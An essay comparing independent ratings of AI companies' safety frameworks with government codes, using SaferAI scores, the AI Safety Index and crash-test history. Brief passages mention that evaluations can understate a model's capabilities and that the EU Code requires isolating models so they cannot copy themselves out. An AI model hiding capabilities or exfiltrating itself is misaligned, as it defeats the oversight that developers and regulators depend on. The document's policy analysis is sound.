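Emmerson and colleagues tested how models behave. The other raters relied mainly on what companies had written, though the Future of Life Institute also considers safety benchmark results. A policy can describe a safeguard well without showing that it works. Anderson-Samways and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's planned protections against misuse were sufficient, because the policy didn't specify precisely how much risk, or what kind, the protections had to remove.

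Tests can also mislead. The same researchers warned that an evaluation shows some of what a model can do, but not the most it can do. In one experiment they cited, a model gave better answers when the user offered it a $300,000 tip. A company that tests without the right prompts could conclude that its model is below a danger threshold when it isn't, and it would still get credit for having a threshold and running the test.

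Regulators face the same difficulty. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms providers partly define. A provider decides what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and it doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling providers how to decide. Raters could also use it to compare where companies had set their limits.

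Outsiders have an even harder time grading whether companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. For example, its entry on how far Anthropic has implemented its framework comes from Anthropic's own survey answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are new, little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. It also cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

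Sometimes a breach, or a possible one, becomes known only because a regulator or a journalist asks. The European Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may not have broken the rule. A rater reading OpenAI's published policies could not have known that its compliance was in question.

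## Ratings that set a stricter standard

Anthropic fulfilled 82% of the UK's list in 2023. Its safety framework scored 34% when SaferAI graded it against risk management in older dangerous industries, and no other company scored higher. SaferAI required more than the British government had, and the two scores come from different documents, two years apart, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

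### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published, using the versions available in October 2025. They took their 65 criteria from a paper that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for use in AI.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements would show that it had reached its limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and the evidence that they work. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

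For each criterion, a framework gets one of seven marks, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary practice. Some criteria count more than others. Firmer promises score higher, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

The December 2025 version of the study gave total scores from 8% to 35%. A revision in 2026 changed them slightly:

| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
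|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
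| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Imaginary company with the best practices | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The imaginary company in the last row combines the best practice found at any real company under each criterion, including Anthropic's risk officer, OpenAI's safety advisory group and G42's management risk committee. It scores 54% (52% in the first version), three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already have.

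Copying existing practices would help AI companies much less with risk analysis than with governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist in banking, aviation and nuclear power, but AI companies have mostly not adopted them. Good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best practice came from a company outside the five leading developers. Those five may be able to learn from smaller companies. But a company whose models are less capable can make promises more easily, because it is less likely to have to keep them.

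The criteria SaferAI adds do not always go further than government texts. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The EU Code already addresses part of that problem by limiting how long a provider can delay publication of evaluators' findings.

### How much risk is too much

SaferAI's criteria on risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept, go well beyond the Seoul text. The Seoul signatories could define an intolerable risk by what a model can do, without saying how likely a disaster would have to be.

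SaferAI splits the definition of a risk tolerance into three equal parts:

- The company describes the harm it won't accept, for each type of risk.
- It attaches a probability to that harm.
- It puts numbers on both the probability and the severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

Meta did best, averaging 28% across the three parts. It got 75% for the first part because it listed the catastrophes it wanted to prevent in each area. It got 10% for the second because it said only that it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks, and it got nothing for the third.

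Those three parts make up 80% of the mark for risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance, for example by consulting regulators or the public. Meta got nothing for that, so its mark was 0.8 × 28%, or about 22%.

OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it did not say how unlikely such harm had to be, and it scored 16%. A company could perfectly describe the harms it won't accept, keep its Seoul promise to set thresholds, and still score no more than 27% here if it gave no probabilities and consulted nobody.

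Yet a full mark would not show that the tolerance was sensible. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework contains a process, and can't tell whether the process is any good. A company could set its danger thresholds too high, or hire auditors who lack expertise, and still score well, so a high score would be weaker evidence that a company is safe than a low score is that its framework is poor. The total is much stricter than a compliance grade based on the Seoul text, but it doesn't fully measure whether a framework is adequate.

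### Grading whether a framework would work

A year earlier, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a way to grade the quality of frameworks directly. Their paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, sets out seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators to help graders apply them.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
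| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the promises are to keep |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have enough power to do their work |
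| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the promises and the reasons for them |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework |

Credibility is the criterion least like a checklist. Suppose a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and to add a filter if the test shows it can. A compliance grader could give full marks for having a test and a safeguard. A grader judging credibility would need to be convinced that following through on those promises would keep risk acceptable. The test would have to detect the danger before release, and the filter would have to stop a determined user.

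Matching the rest of the industry is no defence under this criterion. Alaga and colleagues say the ideal framework might lean toward training no frontier models until someone can formally verify they are safe.

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but the effort falls just short. An F means almost every part needs work.

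These definitions leave much to the grader's judgment. Alaga and colleagues give no sample commitments or weights, and they concede that these judgment calls could limit who can grade credibly. They suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey. Experts could grade separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades, a method known as a Delphi study. Or an auditor could grade a framework after seeing confidential documents and talking to key staff. The paper illustrates the rubric with grades for five sample frameworks and does not rank real companies.

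### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute also relies on expert judgment, but it grades real companies and considers more than their frameworks. For the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators.

Five of the reviewers are academic AI researchers: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

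| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
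| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round down. Anthropic's average was 2.66 on a scale where a B- starts at 2.7, so slightly higher scores from the panel would have given it a B-.

Companies get their worst grades for existential safety, which is also where the index goes furthest beyond government texts. Here, reviewers judge whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The EU Code requires providers to assess loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) after the previous edition that reviewers had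 found it "kind of jarring" how poorly companies scored here while many were pursuing superintelligence.

The index also covers military use of AI and human uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. No company had run such a trial on the flagship model the index graded.

For external evaluation, the institute asked companies about their financial and other ties to the testers. Reviewers thought Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's testers had limited independence because the companies offered them payment. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A compliance grader could easily miss that problem if the guidance required testing only before public release.

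The report's bluntest criticism is of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, for deferring entirely to government guidance. It calls this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. On that view, a company could comply fully with the guidance and still deserve a failing grade.

### Where the criteria get their authority

A rater who grades a company against a government text can say the company should have known what was expected. Raters who set a stricter standard than the text does need another justification.

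SaferAI's argument for a stricter standard is that other dangerous industries already manage risk this way. That is a good reason to expect a named risk owner or an independent audit, since neither depends on how a particular technology works. It is a weaker reason to expect precise probabilities, because aviation and nuclear engineers learned much of what they know from accidents, and the dangers they manage change slowly. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies need more foresight because they may not get to learn from small failures first, but accept that managing AI risk may require methods that nobody has developed.

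SaferAI also chose which lessons to apply. Three of the study's four authors helped write the paper that supplied the criteria, and the weights reflect their view of what matters. The ranking depends on those weights. If governance didn't count and the other three dimensions counted equally, OpenAI would score 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth.

Alaga and colleagues start closer to what companies have already accepted. Their three categories roughly match the outcomes the Seoul commitments were meant to achieve, including managing risk effectively and being accountable for it. A signatory can dispute its grade, but it can't easily object to being graded on whether its framework would achieve those outcomes.

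The AI Safety Index gets its authority mainly from its reviewers' expertise, and some of their judgments are contentious. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Researchers who use interpretability to find and fix dangerous behaviour would probably disagree.

Two of the index's indicators have little to do with how safe a company's models are. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A careful developer might oppose such a ban. Because reviewers set their own weights, readers can't tell how much either indicator affected a grade.

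### How far graders agree

The two main ratings appear to agree quite well. The index's reviewers and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second, and put xAI's last among the five leading developers. They disagreed on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, whose SaferAI scores differed by one point.

But this is not independent confirmation. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers decided the grades. SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy while it still included the general commitment to pause, and the institute's reviewers graded the company after it had dropped that commitment.

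Raters disagree more when they look at different evidence. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but gave Meta 21%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only what companies promise in their frameworks, where Meta is more explicit about how disasters might happen. Other raters also count research and reports on individual models. Averaging the two scores therefore wouldn't show which company is safer.

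It is harder to tell how far graders agree within each rating. At SaferAI, one or two researchers scored each framework and two others reviewed the results, and they kept revising until few disagreements remained. The final scores therefore don't show how much the researchers disagreed at first. However, SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, so a reader can challenge any score.

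The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but its report mentions one disagreement among reviewers, over companies with little public information about whistleblowing. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. With seven reviewers, and fewer in some domains, one severe grader could move a company across a grade boundary.

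### Who the raters are

Several raters have also worked on government guidance or advised officials. Markus Anderljung co-wrote the 2024 rubric before he became a vice-chair for the EU Code, so he was not grading his own text. If he now used the rubric to grade companies' frameworks under the Code, he would be judging documents he had helped to specify.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote. Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, was a founding research director at the British testing body, now called the AI Security Institute. Trager, another reviewer, regularly advises governments and companies. Russell, Maharaj and Tegmark sat as individuals on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), alongside Bengio, a Singaporean official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier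 Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers.

The stricter standards and the government texts come partly from the same small group of people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be between unconnected groups. None of this shows that developers influenced a grade. Revanur has a different tie, because Encode campaigns for AI laws. Her colleague Nathan Calvin was among the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft bill, though that was months after she graded the company.

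SaferAI's tie to G42 is more direct. SaferAI disclosed the tie in its study and published the reasons for its scores, but it was grading a framework that it had helped to write, which it ranked third of twelve.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's funders and leaders also have links to companies in the index. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute's largest known gift came in 2021 from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who is outside these companies. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it leaves the grades to them. xAI's failing grade suggests that Musk's donation did not earn it leniency. Anthropic's first place is harder to interpret, but the company also came first in SaferAI's study and in the 2023 review.

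### What companies did about low grades

The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Some companies evidently care enough to take part. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five companies had answered the survey for the December 2025 edition and called this a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had replied before, did not.

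Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved under pressure. It failed in the 2024 edition, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. It rose to a D in December 2025 and a D+ in July 2026, after publishing a more detailed framework. But American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and Meta had changed its leadership, so the low grades may not have caused the improvement.

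Other companies also weakened their promises. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed a numerical benchmark from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and began to allow comparisons with competitors' risk when deciding on a release. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria. SaferAI had been publishing ratings since October 2024, so the prospect of a lower score did not prevent these changes.

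The law may also discourage companies from making the firm commitments that raters want. SaferAI rewards a company for replacing "may" with "will", but firmer promises bring more legal risk under California's SB 53.

Of the twelve companies, G42 has the strongest commitment to external audits. It promises yearly outside checks on whether it follows its framework. SaferAI, as a rater, may have changed G42's policy here, but if so, it did that by helping to write the framework before grading it.

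## Should independent raters ask for more than governments did?

Suppose a draft code for AI developers has 25 items and Company A meets 20 of them, or 80%. Company A lobbies the drafters, who remove the five items it fails. It now scores 100% without changing its practices. Company B meets 18 of the 20 remaining items and scores 90%, so it looks less careful than Company A.

A rater then publishes a stricter list of 40 items, including the 20 from the final text. Company A meets only those 20 and scores 50%. Company B meets 18 of them and 14 of the other 20, so it scores 80% and overtakes Company A.

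| List | Items | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft before the lobbying | 25 | 20 (80%) | 18 to 23 (72% to 92%) |
| Final text | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Rater's stricter list | 40 | 20 (50%) | 32 (80%) |

Company B's score on the draft depends on how many of the five deleted items it met. If it met at least three, it was ahead of Company A until the lobbying succeeded.

This arithmetic shows how lobbying can distort a grade, but not that the stricter list is better. The five deleted items may have been bad, like the targets for engineering hours in the second draft of the EU Code. If so, Company A's 80% was too low and the final text corrected it.

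The ranking also depends on which items the rater added. If Company A met 18 of the 20 extra items and Company B met four, Company A would lead 95% to 55%. Even Company B's original 80% could be misleading, because the two agreed items it fails might be external evaluation and protection against theft, which could matter more than the 14 extra items it meets.

### The case for the agreed text

A rater who grades against an agreed text leaves the hardest value judgments to governments, such as how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI. A non-profit has no more right to decide that than a developer does. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue that public bodies that answer to citizens should make such choices. They call heavy reliance on industry for technical standards a "democratic deficit".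 They are writing about regulation, but the AI Safety Index's seven reviewers are also unelected.

This argument also weakens the authority of negotiated guidance. If officials accepted a company's wording because they needed its signature, the text reflects the company's values as well as the public's. A rater needs less democratic authority than a regulator because it can't fine a company or block a model, and readers can ignore its grades. A rater would need more authority if a government required companies to have a good grade to win contracts.

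Hadfield and Clark propose separating the value judgment from the technical work. A government would set the outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and audits. These regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving the outcome.

A rater could similarly take the acceptable level of risk from a public body and judge for itself whether a company stays below it. But none of the main texts on frontier AI gives such a level. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophe without stating how unlikely a developer must make one. Until a government sets a level, a rater who wants to grade adequacy has to choose one itself or leave the question to its reviewers.

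An agreed text also lets a company prepare for its requirements, whereas a rater who adds criteria after the fact can mark the company down for something nobody had asked it to do. Raters can avoid most of that unfairness by publishing new criteria a year before using them.

The best argument for the agreed text may be that it holds companies to what they agreed to. A signatory can't easily call the standard unreasonable, and can't rewrite it alone the way it can rewrite its own safety framework.

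Siméon Campos, who founded the rater SaferAI, gave an example of such a rewrite in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). He said that Anthropic removed insider threats from the definition of its level 3 security 10 days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that it had changed its view of the risk. Campos thought this was probably part of the truth, but suspected that the company also wasn't ready to meet the old definition. A grade based on Anthropic's own promises would have shown no breach.

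The EU Code, in the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, still requires signatories to protect their models against insider threats through measures such as background checks. It also requires them to isolate models so that the models can't copy themselves out. A rater using the Code could therefore mark a company down for lacking those protections even after the company had dropped its own promise.

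A rater's standard is not always stricter than a government's. Campos said the Code largely improved on the risk management framework SaferAI had published. He also thought the Code's structure made it harder to game, because each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risk acceptable. Someone grading against the Code could cite that commitment to deny credit for a measure that a company had followed only on paper.

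### The case for grading what safety needs

Most people who look up a developer's safety grade probably want to know whether its models are safe, and a compliance grade doesn't measure that. The public faces the same risk whether a safeguard is missing from the guidance because companies objected to it, because the drafters ran out of time, or because nobody had yet discovered the danger. On this view, a rater who knows that a safeguard matters should grade developers on it even if the guidance omits it.

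In March 2025, Anselm Küsters, a digital policy expert at the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank, warned that the EU Code could become a meaningless document that merely legitimised existing practices. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, which he submitted to the European Commission, he complained that the draft mostly codified what large American technology companies already did. He wanted the Code to set clear standards, protect smaller companies and prepare for future threats.

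He thought the drafters had severely restricted external audits, and that this favoured dominant companies because they could more easily run audits internally. He objected to replacing regular reassessments with occasional ones, since new risks can appear without warning. He also feared that without explicit protection for whistleblowers, information about dangers would come out too late.

Some of these criticisms apply less strongly to the final Code. The drafters restored six-monthly updates for the most capable models and kept the requirement for external evaluation. They also restored protection for whistleblowers, but in a weaker form. The final text lists not retaliating against them as a possible sign of a healthy risk culture.

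Küsters was asking for a better Code and did not discuss ratings. But if he is right that a text mainly records what leading companies do, a perfect score against that text shows only that a company resembles its competitors. A rater would need another standard to tell whether all the companies are taking too much risk.

A rater who goes beyond government guidance can be accused of choosing criteria arbitrarily. The rater can partly answer this by publishing a reason for each criterion and showing how the ranking changes with different weights. In SaferAI's study, for instance, Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI disappears if governance is given no weight. A rater can also ask people with different views to choose criteria independently, then keep only those that most of them select. None of these steps proves that meeting a criterion reduces harm, which would be the best justification for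 including it.

### Companies can stop cooperating

A company that expects a low grade may stop answering a rater's questions or replace a firm promise with a vague one. The public would then know less, and the company might take fewer precautions. This is less likely if the rater sticks to the agreed text, because the company has already accepted that standard.

Companies often overstate how badly a new requirement will hurt them. Nemitz and Oueslati write that companies tend to complain first and comply later. They give the example of Google, which once claimed it couldn't handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask for the deletion of information about them. Google now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. But it had to obey that law, while a company can complain about a rater's standard and never meet it.

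Raters can at least give no points for a missing answer, so that a company gains nothing by withholding a bad one. If they also give separate credit for disclosure, a company that admits a weakness will score higher than one that hides it. Neither step will help much with a company that doesn't care about its grade.

Ball (2025) proposes a stronger incentive in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The scheme would give developers a financial reason to accept a strict standard and give the private bodies some public authority.

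That incentive would harm the public. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account. The victim might no longer be able to sue the developer, so a lenient certifier could leave the victim worse off than having no certifier. Ball wants several bodies to compete and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Without effective safeguards, developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, much as critics feared they would choose evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill.

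### Publishing two grades

A rater could avoid choosing between the standards by publishing separate grades for compliance and adequacy. If we treat the stricter list in the opening example as a measure of adequacy, Company A would get 100% for compliance and 50% for adequacy, and Company B would get 90% and 80%. Readers could see that Company A keeps an undemanding agreement and that Company B does more overall but breaks two of the agreed rules.

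Giving two grades would also help expose changes in the guidance. If Company B lobbied successfully against the two items it fails, its compliance grade would rise to 100% while its adequacy grade stayed at 80%. Anyone comparing its grades before and after would have reason to check whether the guidance had changed.

The main objection is that the public may not be able to tell the grades apart. Company A would advertise its 100%, and a journalist might report only that number. Fewer than half of the volunteers who tried Emmerson and colleagues' website said they understood what its scores did not represent, even though the site had only one kind of grade.

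A rater could present the grades in different forms, with a letter for adequacy and a short statement for compliance, such as "breaks two of the 20 agreed rules", followed by the rules broken. Readers would be less likely to mistake that statement for a verdict on safety. A rater should not average the grades, because Companies A and B would then get 75% and 85%, and readers could not tell which company had broken its word.

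Another solution is to mark the official minimum on the stricter scale. In the example, full compliance would score 50%, so readers could see how far the guidance fell short of the rater's standard. But Company B would score well above 50% while still failing two of the agreed items, so the rater would need to list those failures too.

### The EU's "state of the art"

One duty in the EU Code could bring the two kinds of grade closer together. Signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and keeping it at least at that level. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept.

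The Code applies the same standard to parts of the testing. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to draw out what a model can do, and must at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse it. If a university published a much better technique in 2027, a signatory that still relied on methods from 2025 could fall below the standard even though the Code hadn't changed. A rater who marked the signatory down for this would be holding it to a commitment it had already made.

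Campos expected the AI Office to update the meaning of "state of the art" from time to time, so that the requirements would keep up with the frontier. He had noticed that companies adopted different practices and that no company was better than the others on everything. A standard that combined their best practices would therefore require something new from every company. In the opening example, the two companies together cover 34 of the 40 items, so Company A would need to add 14 practices and Company B two.

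But the duty has limits. According to the Code's introductory principles, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a provider can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. Elsewhere the Code requires only "appropriate" measures, which its glossary allows to be best practice. Best practice is whatever providers accept as best "at any given point in time", so a company could argue in those places that it need only do what its competitors do.

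A signatory must keep a record of why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method. It must show the AI Office this record on request but need not publish it. The AI Office could therefore challenge a weak justification that outside raters would not see.

What counts as state of the art could also stop changing in practice. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as outlining state-of-the-art practices, so a provider might infer that following the measures of July 2025 is enough, although that would ignore its duty to keep its framework up to date. The chairs who wrote the chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue continuing guidance. Companies also have a say in this through the signatories' taskforce.

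If leading developers abandon an expensive safeguard, the industry's best practice may get worse. The state of the art should be less affected, because a testing method doesn't become less advanced when companies stop using it. The forefront of governance is harder to identify. Anthropic argued that its current policy improved on its old promise to pause. The AI Office, or a rater, would have to judge the arguments for that claim, because no benchmark can test it.

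Even a rising standard might remain too low. SaferAI's imaginary company, which combined the best practices of all the real ones, earned only slightly more than half marks. Outside research could raise the state of the art further, but in a young field the best available method may still miss a serious danger. A rater could give a company full marks for using that method and still conclude that the company should not release the model.

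### Crash ratings that went beyond the law

Car safety provides the best evidence on whether ratings stricter than the law can change an industry. In the mid-1990s, European law required only one crash test, a frontal crash at 30 mph, according to AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Cars were tested without dummies and passed or failed only on how far the steering wheel moved. The EU wanted tougher tests, but carmakers lobbied hard to weaken them. After the European Parliament intervened, the EU agreed on new tests that would not apply to every new car until October 2003.

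The British, Swedish and Dutch governments helped to found Euro NCAP, a car safety rating programme, with the AA, a British motoring organisation, and an international motoring federation. Euro NCAP treated the new legal minimum as worth roughly one star and crashed cars at a higher speed than the legal test did. The governments were backing a rating stricter than their own law, which gave it a kind of public authority that most AI raters lack.

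Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four, four other small cars got two, and the Rover 100 got one, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017). All seven cars were legal. Leading manufacturers attacked the tests and said four stars were "impossible". Five months later, the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars to get four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997).

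The Rover 100 could legally have stayed on sale unchanged until 2003, but its maker withdrew it within six months of the rating. The AA credits the rating for the withdrawal. The AA helped create the programme and so has an interest in its reputation, but the timing supports its account.

Later crash data suggest that the star ratings reflected real differences in safety. The European Commission reported that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. By 2017, manufacturers were supporting the development of new Euro NCAP tests. That gives the programme access to their expertise, but also gives them a chance to influence their own rater.

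Carmakers responded much less to Euro NCAP's scores for protecting pedestrians. An older European Commission page reports that fewer than 7% of the cars tested had earned three stars for this and only one had earned four. The Commission expected improvement only once new legislation took effect. Carmakers probably responded less because buyers will pay to protect themselves and their families, but pedestrians have no say in which cars those buyers choose. Most victims of a biological attack planned with an AI model would likewise have no say in which models customers choose, so customers may not put much pressure on developers to prevent one.

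### A stricter test in the United States

By 2012 almost every new car earned a good rating in the older frontal crash test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that insurers fund. That test involves 40% of the car's width. Adrian Lund, the president of the IIHS, said that most carmakers designed vehicles to "ace" the existing tests but had not addressed crashes involving only a front corner, according to Automotive Fleet.

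Those crashes accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The institute therefore added a test in which 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Because the institute chose this criterion by studying who was still dying, it had a much better answer to the charge of arbitrariness than expert opinion alone.

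Of the first 11 luxury cars tested, two got the top rating of good, one was rated acceptable, four marginal and four poor. A Consumer Reports expert predicted that it would take five to ten years for every manufacturer to do well (Los Angeles Times, *Many cars flunk new type of crash test*).

Mercedes, whose C-Class was rated poor, said the test represented an unusually severe and uncommon crash. It expressed full confidence in the car and "less confidence in any test that doesn't reflect that" (Insurance-Canada.ca, *Bad Crash Test results for Luxury Cars*, 2012). Toyota, which had two poor results, said it would "respond to the challenge".

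Yet Mercedes soon reprogrammed the C-Class's side curtain airbags to open in this kind of crash, starting with cars built after December 2012. It left the structure unchanged (IIHS's *Small overlap front* describes both versions), and the rating rose from poor to marginal.

Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to do well. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on business* found that the dealers that supplied figures reported selling 41% more of the top-rated S60 in the week after the announcement than in the week before. One week of sales is weak evidence of a lasting effect, but AI developers have no comparable evidence that a good safety grade wins customers.

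By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. But IIHS had been testing only the driver's side. Its *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when engineers crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did well enough to earn a good rating there too. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than the driver-side crash had pushed it into the driver's.

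The institute had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more vehicles quickly, so the gap wasn't simply an attempt to game the test. It still shows that manufacturers improve only as far as a stricter standard requires. The institute began testing the passenger side in 2017, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle earned a good rating on both sides.

Higher ratings also corresponded to a lower risk of death on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after allowing for differences such as the driver's age and the car's weight. The figure was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal cars, but the result for marginal cars was not statistically significant. The evidence of a real benefit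 was therefore weakest for Mercedes' improvement from poor to marginal.

IIHS (2026) estimated that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. That is probably too high, because the researchers compared actual deaths with the number expected if the share of vehicles rated good had never risen, and some manufacturers would have improved their vehicles anyway. The influence of the institute's roof-strength test is clearer. IIHS dropped it in 2022, after the federal government had adopted similar standards. A rating that goes beyond the law may thus show what a stricter law could require.

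### Why documents are harder to grade than crashes

The institute could crash a C-Class whether or not Mercedes approved of the test, but someone grading a safety framework sees only what the company chose to write. Adding a paragraph to a framework is also much cheaper than redesigning a car, so a stricter checklist may produce longer documents without making models safer.

Even crash raters sometimes rely on the manufacturer. IIHS based the Mercedes C-Class's rating in its older frontal test on a crash test that Mercedes ran. That works reasonably well when everyone knows how to run the test and which measurements count. An AI rater who accepts a developer's claim that its safeguards against biological misuse are adequate has far less to check.

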